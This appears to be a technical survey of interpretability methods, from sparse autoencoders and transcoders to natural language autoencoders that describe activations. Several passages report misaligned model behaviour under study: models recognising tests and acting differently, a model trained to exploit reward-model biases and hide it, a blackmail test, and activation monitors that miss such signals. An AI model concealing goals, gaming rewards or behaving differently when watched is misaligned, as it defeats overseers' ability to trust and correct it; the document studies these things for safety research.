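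The post's main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on existing tests but had become good at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers edited its activations by subtracting a direction associated with this recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8 per cent of the time. SAEs did no better at this than simple steering, which adds or subtracts one direction.

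### Finding what nobody was looking for

All of these contests had a known target, which favours methods trained on labelled examples. The usual defence of SAEs is that they can suggest something nobody had thought to label. Kenny Peng and colleagues put this in the title of a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. *A Pragmatic Vision* agrees, crediting SAEs with revealing that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and with uncovering implicit planning.

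It also cites an audit in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others, who did not know the goal, found it with the help of SAEs. This is a better test of discovery than a probing contest, although plain semantic search was also a good baseline in that exercise.

SAEs have also exposed faults in datasets. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so any probe could have learned to detect punctuation. They corrected the data before running their comparison. The correction also helped the linear probes, so the comparison somewhat understates what the SAE contributed.

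Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, where ChatGPT's answers ended in a full stop more often. They later showed that an ordinary probe could reveal the same flaw if they ran it over a large body of text and looked at what activated it most. An SAE is more practical here in that someone may already have trained and labelled it, and it gives researchers many separate leads instead of one.

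Olah's distinction between describing an activation and replacing a computation offers another defence of SAEs. An SAE only describes activations, whereas a transcoder replaces one of the model's steps and can get that step wrong. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly ranks claims about features by strength, from claims that a feature is present in an activation to claims that explain the model's computation, and requires an intervention for the strongest claims.

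This defence works for positive findings, which a researcher can check. If a latent seems to represent living rooms, someone can test that by translating the phrase or ablating the latent. The defence doesn't work when, for example, an auditor finds no latent for deception and concludes that the model doesn't represent it. Another training seed might have produced one, a more specific latent might have absorbed it, or the information might be in the part of the activation that the SAE failed to rebuild.

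## Transcoders and replacement models: explaining computation with a trained stand-in

A sparse autoencoder may show that an activation contains "Texas", but not how the model got there from "Dallas". Much of that work happens in MLP layers. A latent before an MLP can affect a latent after it through thousands of neurons, and the effect changes with every input. A transcoder gets around this by standing in for the MLP. It is a wider network that receives the MLP's input x and learns to predict the MLP's output using only a few active units. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give it the same encoder and decoder as an SAE,

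z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) and T(x) = W_dec z + b_dec,

but train it to match the MLP's output instead of its own input, by minimising the average of

‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ.

People who work with transcoders usually call an entry of z a feature, but an entry, like an SAE latent, may not match anything in the model.

With a transcoder in place of each MLP, the connections between features become simple. Feature i writes to the residual stream along its column of W_dec, which we can call dᵢ. A feature j in a later layer reads from the stream along its row of W_enc, eⱼ. Leaving out attention and rescaling, i contributes

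zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

to the input of j. The first factor depends on the prompt, while the second stays the same for every prompt, so a researcher can learn something about a feature from the weights alone. Dunefsky and colleagues compared one early GPT-2 Small feature with the vectors for every token in the vocabulary. The best matches were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Polish and similar surnames.

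Transcoders compare well with SAEs. In a blind test on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE latents. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared the two methods on a controlled testbed with known features. The transcoder's output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 to the true ones, compared with 0.47 for the SAE's. The suggested reason is that an SAE can use any directions that rebuild an activation, but a transcoder has to reproduce what the MLP does across many inputs.

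### One feature for many layers

Models often amplify the same information in layer after layer, and separate transcoders turn this into a long chain of near-identical features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore used a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature still reads from the residual stream at one layer, but it can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ, the features there are

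a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ),

and the prediction for that layer's MLP output is

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a₁ + D_{2→ℓ} a₂ + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ.

Training minimises the squared errors, added up over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty

λ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖dᵢ‖ aᵢ),

where dᵢ is now the list of everything feature i writes, with its output vectors for all layers joined end to end, and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty comes close to counting active features.

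The largest version, for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token. In a smaller research model given an analogy about capital cities, the average path from prompt to answer was 2.3 steps long with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others on one prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made one for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The method goes like this:

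1. Swap the transcoder in for all the MLPs. The result is the replacement model.
2. Run the original model on the prompt and save its attention patterns, meaning how strongly each head reads from each position. Hold these fixed in the replacement model, along with the factors that rescale the residual stream.
3. At each layer and position, add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction.
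4. For each active feature and for the output, calculate how much every earlier feature, token and error term contributed. With attention frozen, a contribution is the earlier activation times a weight that is fixed for this prompt.
5. Remove the parts with little influence on the output.

After step 1 alone, the best replacement for an 18-layer research model picked the same next word as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, to exclude easy cases. After step 3, the two models agree completely on the prompt, but this is not evidence that the transcoder is accurate, because the error terms would make them agree even if the transcoder's weights were random.

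To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute size of each contribution and rescale the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, the influence along routes of every length is

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

Suppose "Austin" gets 75 per cent of its input from a "Texas" feature and 25 per cent from an error term, and the "Texas" feature gets half of its input from the token "Dallas" and half from another error term. Then 37.5 per cent of the influence on "Austin" traces back to "Dallas". The other 62.5 per cent traces back to error terms, which have no inputs and no interpretation. In one of the team's example graphs, the share that traced back to the prompt was 61 per cent with a cross-layer transcoder and 37 per cent with separate transcoders.

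The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence, which typically reduces nodes tenfold and connections about 500-fold. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand, for example into a single "Texas" box. This takes a lot of time and makes the published diagram partly a hand-written explanation.

Error terms can hide what a researcher wants to know. When Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the team could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Frozen attention patterns also hide why a head attends to a particular word. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" caused this, but the hand-written account of induction heads is more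 informative about why a head attended to it.

### A feature the layer doesn't have

Even without any error, a transcoder can get a layer's mechanism wrong. Olah showed this with a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in a list:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

Most numbers in the training data were zero, and the rest were random values between −1 and 1. On this data, the transcoder learned almost exactly the right features, one for each ReLU. Olah then made a single point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear again and again, in about 5 per cent of the data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that adds

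p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output, where λ and b are constants. It also changed its ordinary features for the first three numbers so that they were inactive at p. With λ = 1 and b = 2, the result looks like this (first three numbers only):

| | True layer | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Active units at p | 3 | 1 |
| Output at p | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Output if the first number rises to 1.1 | (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) |

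The transcoder has memorised p, although the layer treats p like any other input. This can happen only if p recurs in the transcoder's training data and training rewards sparsity, since the benefit of the extra feature is that one unit replaces three. In Olah's experiments, the product of repetition and sparsity pressure controlled whether the feature appeared. Language models are a harder case because they memorise some text themselves, so a feature for one famous passage could be a real part of the model or something the transcoder added.

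The last row of the table suggests a repair. The Jacobian of a layer lists how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At p, each of the true layer's outputs depends only on its own input, whereas in the transcoder all three depend on all three. Olah added a penalty for the difference,

‖J_MLP − J_T‖²,

which training can estimate cheaply by testing random directions instead of computing the whole table. The memorised feature disappeared, though the features for the first three numbers stayed slightly off.

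Olah points out two limits of matching the Jacobian. A transcoder can improve its match artificially by learning features with large weights and very negative biases, which change the Jacobian a lot but are barely active and so barely penalised. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also do other jobs, the Jacobian will contain traces of those jobs, and a good explanation should leave them out. Existing transcoders are still some way from a perfect match. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that in the late layers of Gemma 3 models, transcoders matched the Jacobian less well than a sparse set of the model's own neurons, and that the match they achieved came almost entirely from features that copy neurons.

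### Skipping the second step

A per-layer transcoder's computation can differ only so much from the model's, because it has to reproduce each layer's output from that layer's own input. Olah compares this to making two sorting programs agree on the state of the list after every step. A cross-layer transcoder must also match every layer's output, but it has more freedom because it can calculate a late output directly from an early input.

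*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested what happens with this freedom on a network whose weights the researchers had set by hand. It takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), so the answer is true if a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1),

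and the second computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), e and g are 1, so i is 1. If c equals d, at most one of the four values is 1, and i is 0.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It rebuilt both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Instead, eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs with a true answer and wrote the results for both layers at once, and the other four handled the cases where a pair matched. Separate transcoders also rebuilt both layers perfectly, but their second layer read e, f, g and h, as the real one does.

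One step is enough because a single unit such as ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) equals 1 for (1, −1, 1, −1) and 0 for the other 15 inputs. Four such units can compute i directly from a, b, c and d. The transcoder and the real network differ if someone sets e to 0 between the two layers. On (1, −1, 1, −1), the real network then computes ReLU(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1) = 0, so its answer changes to false. The transcoder still gives 1 because it computes i from the inputs alone.

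The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers. Concatenated, the nine vectors have length √9 = 3. If c and the activation both equal 1, the penalty for this feature is tanh(3), or about 0.995. The total penalty for nine separate features that each write to one layer would be 9 × tanh(1), or about 6.85. Once an early feature is active, it can write to later layers with almost no added penalty, so the penalty does little to encourage learning a new feature in the middle of a computation. In designs that limit the number of active features instead, the extra outputs don't count toward the limit.

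The researchers suggested adding up the lengths for each layer separately, which would give 9 instead of 3 in this example, but had not tried it. One commenter on an early version of the work had tried it on a Qwen 3 model and saw little change in how activity was distributed across layers. The tanh may be part of the reason, since tanh(9) is hardly larger than tanh(3).

Other commenters questioned how much the toy example matters. One noted that a single layer can compute this function and asked why showing it in one step would be a problem. The researchers replied that a transcoder is meant to show how the model solved the task, and here the model used two steps. Another commenter cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested trying inputs other than 1 and −1. The four-unit shortcut does fail on the input (1.5, −1.5, 0, 0), where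 it gives 0 and the real network gives 1. The researchers hadn't run this test on their trained transcoder, and it would have strengthened their case.

### GPT-2, Gemma and the MIT licence

Nobody knows the true steps in a language model, so the evidence there is indirect. In cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had about the same number of active features in each layer. In graphs for Gemma-2-2B made with a cross-layer transcoder, the first two layers supplied nearly all of the contribution to the top prediction, but with per-layer transcoders the total grew steadily with depth.

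Step-skipping would produce this pattern, but so would merging repeated copies of a feature, which cross-layer transcoders are designed to do. The Gemma comparison also used transcoders from two groups, so other differences in training may have contributed.

The most detailed case is the MIT software licence, which Gemma-2-2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the per-layer graph, this prediction comes from two groups of features together: one promotes any form of "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes another present-tense verb. If this graph is right, the model uses general grammar and adds a little memorisation. The cross-layer graph has nothing equivalent to the verb-list features. It connects "sell" mostly to features in the first two layers, which suggests that the model just looks up the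 memorised text.

The verb-list features do seem to be real. They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect in a licence the researchers had made up. One commenter thought the case showed only that this transcoder had missed one feature. The researchers answered that they would expect this kind of omission, given their argument about the penalty. They also admit that the model may use a lookup here and that the steps in between may be an artifact of the per-layer transcoder. The effect of suppressing the features makes this less likely, but a direction can change the output without being part of the normal computation, as with the subspaces that Makelov and colleagues studied.

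Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a similar discrepancy themselves. On "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", their per-layer graph showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds reinforced each other through several layers. The cross-layer graph showed none of this. If the model works as the per-layer graph shows, they wrote, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful.

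The explanation also depends on how many features the transcoder has. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Features tended to become more specific as the transcoder grew. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained transcoders on a language model with 67 million parameters and found that the number of features in use rose roughly in line with the number available. Their own method, which splits the model's weights into simple parts, used 6,500 to 7,000 parts at all four sizes they tried. They argue that because a transcoder has a different form from the network, it is hard to relate its features to the weights that do the computing, or to predict how the model will behave on other kinds of data.

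### Planning a rhyme

The best reason to take attribution graphs seriously is that they have led researchers to unexpected findings that they could then confirm in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the second line had begun, and that influenced both the last word and the earlier word "like". The researchers had expected the model to pick the rhyme only when it reached the last word.

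They then changed these features in Haiku itself. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write the line to end with "habit". Suppressing both words and adding a feature for "green" changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70 per cent of the time. In one poem, the line changed from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

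This is strong evidence that Haiku can choose a rhyme in advance and write towards it. The result is ordinary text from the original model, so we can judge it without trusting the transcoder. It is less clear how often Haiku plans, because the team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. In the others, either Haiku didn't plan or the transcoder had no feature for the word.

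A successful intervention is evidence for the step it tests, unless the setup guarantees the result. In these experiments, the researchers fix the MLP outputs at altered values up to a chosen layer and let the model run normally from there. If a "Dallas" feature writes along a direction that a "Texas" feature reads before that layer, suppressing the "Dallas" feature has to weaken the "Texas" feature, because the graph and the experiment use the same weights. Effects after that layer aren't guaranteed in this way, so they do test the explanation. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the answer depends on the state.

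An intervention can also have the predicted effect when the graph is missing a step. In the XOR network, changing the input *a* changes the answer whether the computation takes one step or two, so an experiment on the early features would seem to confirm the transcoder's shortcut. Only an intervention between the two layers reveals the missing step, and a researcher who doesn't suspect that a step is missing has no particular reason to intervene there.

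The researchers also have some freedom in these tests. They usually alter a whole group of features at once, try several layers and report the one with the largest effect. To change the output, they often have to push features to a negative multiple of their normal value instead of removing them. Agreement with the graph in these tests can be rough. For example, Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly by working out the last digit and the approximate size of the sum separately. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Haiku answered 98, as if both numbers ended in 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91.

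Ameisen and colleagues also measured agreement more systematically on their research model. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. In a second test, they made the same change in the original model and in the replacement with error terms. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Because the discrepancies grew from layer to layer and the sizes of the effects could be badly wrong, a short link in a graph deserves more trust than a long chain.

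The published cases are also a selection. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Neuronpedia, a platform for sharing interpretability results, reports that several groups have since built their own versions of the method for open models and reproduced many of the findings. The findings are therefore less likely to be peculiar to one company's model or code. The reproductions are weaker evidence that the graphs are faithful, because groups that train the same kind of transcoder with the same kind of penalty could all miss the same steps.

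## Language models trained to describe activations in words

A transcoder feature or SAE latent means little until someone has labelled it. Another approach trains a language model to take the activation itself as input and describe it in words. The description is easy to read, and the method needs no dictionary of features. But a language model has far more capacity than a probe or a mask, and its description can be convincing without being accurate.

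### From activation to text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced one such method. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor is trained to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Like an SAE, it compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is English.

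1. Take an activation h from a middle or late layer.
2. Insert h, suitably rescaled, into the verbalizer's prompt at a place where the vector for a token would normally go. The prompt asks for a description of the vector, and the verbalizer writes four or five short passages.
3. Give the text to the reconstructor, which has only the model's layers up to the one that h came from. A learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into an estimate, ĥ.
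4. Adjust the reconstructor by gradient descent to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖².
5. Train the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, because gradients can't pass through a choice of words. Descriptions that lead to a smaller error become more likely.

The team reports the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder gets 0.15, its FVE is 0.7.

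This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. Without preparation, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never seen an activation in place of a token. The team therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Claude couldn't see the activations, so it was summarising the snippets. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This warm start gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty kept the verbalizer close to its initial style. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

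A verbalizer could also encode information in its wording that the reconstructor can use but a person can't see. To test for this, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely mostly on what the words mean.

### Questions with known answers

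An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation. Training it requires questions whose answers researchers already know. In one training example, a user asks a chatbot to work a paradox about quantum mechanics into its next response, then asks whether it has any interesting ideas to discuss. The researchers save activations from this conversation and ask the oracle how the chatbot engages the user, which they already know from the user's instruction.

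An oracle lets a researcher ask about things an autoencoder's description might never mention, such as whether a model has recognised that it is being tested. But researchers train it only on questions whose answers they can establish, then use it on questions they have no other way to answer. The question can also suggest the answer. If a researcher asks whether a model inferred that its user speaks Russian, the oracle can guess "yes" without using the activation.

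Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered their scores by up to 10 per cent. One oracle, asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, produced a fabricated explanation about memorable brand names. The team used a single narrow set of training questions, so better-trained oracles may be more reliable. Starting an oracle from a trained verbalizer helped, but first training the model to reproduce the tokens just before the activation often worked just as well and took less compute.

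### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

To find out whether the descriptions have anything to do with the model's behaviour, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited them. They used the couplet about the carrot, for which earlier work had found that Claude Haiku 3.5 picks its rhyme in advance. In Claude Opus 4.6, the description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit again and again. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran both versions through the reconstructor. If Δ is the difference between the two rebuilt activations, they replaced the model's own activation at the line break with

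h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change. About half of the attempts worked, with lines that ended in "mouse" or "house". Others produced phrases such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction did nothing in Opus 4.6. It did work in Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where the earlier work had located the planning.

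A vector made from text that repeatedly mentions mice might make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus nearly always gave an even number. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference between the vectors made from the two versions. Odd answers became more common, and a random vector had less effect. The edit contains no number for the model to copy, so this is better evidence that the descriptions captured something the model uses. However, the behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

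The most convincing case involves an unexplained fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, the descriptions referred to the user as Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian after the team replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In four other conversations, which ended in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, the descriptions also referred early on to the language of the eventual reply. The team suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the replies in the original language, and they found such examples in the training data. This finding doesn't depend on trusting the autoencoder, because the team used it only to decide where to look.

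### An audit with a planted answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the method on a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Its training text included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. An auditing agent, itself a language model, had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws.

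Agents with an autoencoder could do this without access to any of the training data, a result the team had not reliably seen with earlier tools. A typical successful agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found descriptions that linked the chocolate to known reward-model biases. SAEs trained on the same kind of general text revealed the model's tendency to add chocolate but not the idea behind it. When agents could search only the early training text, which contained the invented study, a plain search worked well and the autoencoder did not improve the results.

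The verbalizer in this audit was itself a copy of the altered model, so it had already learned about the invented study. It might have recalled the study instead of reading it from the activation. But an autoencoder trained at a later layer produced descriptions that did not mention reward models, which suggests that the activation matters. An auditor may not care about the difference, since the description reveals a true fact about the model either way. Still, the result is weaker evidence that a description reports what a particular activation contains. The researchers had also revised the marking scheme to give credit for evidence from a model's internals, after finding that the previous version undervalued it. This change seems fair, but it favors the kind of tool they were testing.

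### Kings who aren't in the text

Descriptions often contain details that the verbalizer made up. Given a passage on Korean history, the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 produced a reference to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The team had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into separate claims and check each one against the original text:

| Kind of claim | Example | Supported by the text |
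|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns Korean dynastic records | 64% |
| Entity | It mentions a figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | It contains a particular quotation | 24% |

About a third of the claims about themes and roughly three quarters of those about entities and details failed the check. False claims were usually closely related to the subject, and their rate stayed about the same throughout training. The descriptions generally agreed with the SAE features active on the same text, but those features are often too broad to confirm a specific claim.

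Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens, since such claims were more often true. But recurring claims aren't independent evidence, because the same verbalizer writes every description and neighbouring activations can have a lot in common. The team also deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim did more damage on average than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to identify individual false claims.

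All these checks test claims about the text the model was reading, which a person can look up. The error rate for claims about the model's plans or suspicions is unknown, because there is no similar record to check them against.

### Carthage and the false start

Since the warm start consists of another model's guesses, their errors might survive into the finished autoencoder. In 2026, another group tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, using Anthropic's released code.

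The researchers first added the same sentence to every summary Claude wrote: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably added it to its descriptions. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 of the 780 training steps. A sentence that never varies gives the reconstructor no information, and this one used up part of a 150-token limit. The researchers then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into everything it wrote, so that the sentiment would be harder to separate from the content. Only 9 per cent of descriptions still mentioned the city after 100 steps, and 0.6 per cent after 200.

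Training therefore removes material that doesn't help reconstruction, but false statements can help reconstruction. In the third experiment, the researchers told Claude to make its statements false. For an advertisement about a Latin American textile workshop, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers then compared the resulting autoencoder with an ordinary one, counting a claim as plausible if Claude Opus 4.8 judged it true of the text.

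| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder with the false start rebuilt activations almost as well as the ordinary one, even though 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible. Training improved the ordinary autoencoder's reconstructions but also made its claims less plausible.

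One of the researchers' two hypotheses is that the reconstruction depends mostly on a few true fragments. Even when Claude was making things up, it nearly always quoted the last words of the snippet correctly. Earlier work had found that the last paragraph of a description, which covers the final token, matters far more than the others, and an autoencoder trained on the last paragraphs alone reached an FVE of 0.67. The correct fragments also suggest that the 99.3 per cent figure is harsh. In one published example, the false-start description identified the final word fragment correctly, so the judge may have marked down claims that were partly right.

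The other hypothesis is that the false claims follow a regular pattern, which the reconstructor learns to decode. The researchers compare this to subliminal learning, in which a model that prefers a certain animal writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers acquires the same preference.

A short argument shows why reconstruction can't rule this out. Let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor, and π any rule that exchanges descriptions one for one, for example by swapping dogs with baking. Suppose the verbalizer now writes π(V(h)), and the reconstructor undoes the swap before it reads the text. The rebuilt activation is

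R(π⁻¹(π(V(h)))) = R(V(h)),

so the error is exactly the same, although every passage about dogs now comes with a description of baking. Paraphrasing wouldn't reveal the swap either, because "a cake recipe" and "instructions for making a cake" would both lead back to dogs. Anthropic's paraphrase tests are evidence against codes hidden in the choice or order of words, but not against false statements with a stable meaning. Only the warm start and the style penalty favour the true version, together with whatever the two halves already know about language. That knowledge seems to matter, since the false start began with a much lower FVE.

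These experiments used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of what Anthropic used for the same model. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 makes far more true claims than any of the Qwen versions, so larger models may be less prone to the problem. But its FVE was 0.61, lower than the 0.68 of the version with the false start, so a better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a truer description.

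### Finding a state without explaining it

When Anthropic announced the method, it called an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld object to this definition in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026). They argue that a description only has to identify an activation for the reconstructor to recover it, and that identifying an activation is different from explaining what it does.

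A description of an activation might have two parts. The first lists words that activate the state, such as "unfortunately", and the second interprets the state as a decision to break bad news gently. The first part may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the reconstruction score only as far as the new wording changed the rebuilt vector. Altering the state could distinguish the two interpretations, because they predict different effects on the model's behaviour. Researchers ran a test of this kind when they swapped Haiku's "Texas" features for "California" ones.

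Šekrst and Geld argue that the rabbit and reward experiments are not counterexamples, even though changing a description changed what the model did. They say that the edited word selected a different activation, and that steering the model then showed what this activation does. The evidence came from the steering, and a wrong description that selected the same activation would have had the same reconstruction score. This seems right, so a description's FVE should not increase anyone's confidence in its account of the model's motives. The descriptions can still be a useful source of ideas, as the Russian replies showed.

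The objection matters most for evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that someone is testing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response and flagged the response if any of them referred to a test. They flagged 4 per cent of ordinary coding sessions, and more than 5 per cent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its own text. The rate fell when they made the prompts more realistic or steered the model away from a direction associated with being tested, and rose when they steered the model towards that direction.

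Something in the model therefore tracks the difference between a test and normal use. Šekrst and Geld point out that this need not be a belief about being tested. A state that detects artificial prompts or a benchmark's format would respond the same way to all these changes. They think Anthropic's advice to confirm a description by other means works best for ordinary behaviour, where other means exist. If the description is of a hidden goal in a model that nobody has deliberately altered, there may be no known answer to check it against.

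Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model to write example texts that strongly activate a given direction, rather than describe it. Anyone can check an example by running the original model on it and measuring the activation, so the examples can't be wrong in the way that a description can. On unfamiliar activations, the texts came closer to the target than those from a natural language autoencoder or a search through existing text. They also activated 89 per cent of the SAE features held out of training. But a person still has to work out what the examples have in common, and texts that activate a direction don't show what the model does with it.

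### Reading activations while a model runs

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has since shifted from trying to fully explain neural networks to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. The team made this change partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who monitor only its text may miss more of what it is doing.

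Lindsey says that translating activations into text is proving tractable, whereas a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to achieve. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The autoencoders of May 2026 write about 500 tokens for every activation they describe, so applying them to more than about 10,000 tokens of a single transcript was impractical. A monitor that samples tokens can miss the important ones, and the descriptions can omit a signal even when the right tokens are sampled. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The descriptions flagged fewer of these responses than a plain reading of the text did, and they did not mention the suspicion even at tokens right next to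 where the model wrote it.

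## Explaining a model by its own neurons, with no trained dictionary

SAEs, transcoders and language models that describe activations all put a second trained object between the researcher and the model. MLP neurons are already part of the model, so they can't be artifacts of training a dictionary. Researchers moved away from neurons because most seemed uninterpretable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata recalls the evidence that persuaded them. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A 2023 study of a one-layer language model scored neurons for interpretability out of 14, and the median neuron got 0. That year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

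Most researchers blamed superposition for making neurons hard to interpret, so they trained dictionaries to separate the features. In 2026, several groups returned to neurons, using better tools and newer models, and found them much more useful than earlier work had suggested.

### One neuron, two signs

Most current language models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two numbers together. For an input x, a neuron computes

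g = w_gate · x, u = w_up · x and a = σ(g)u,

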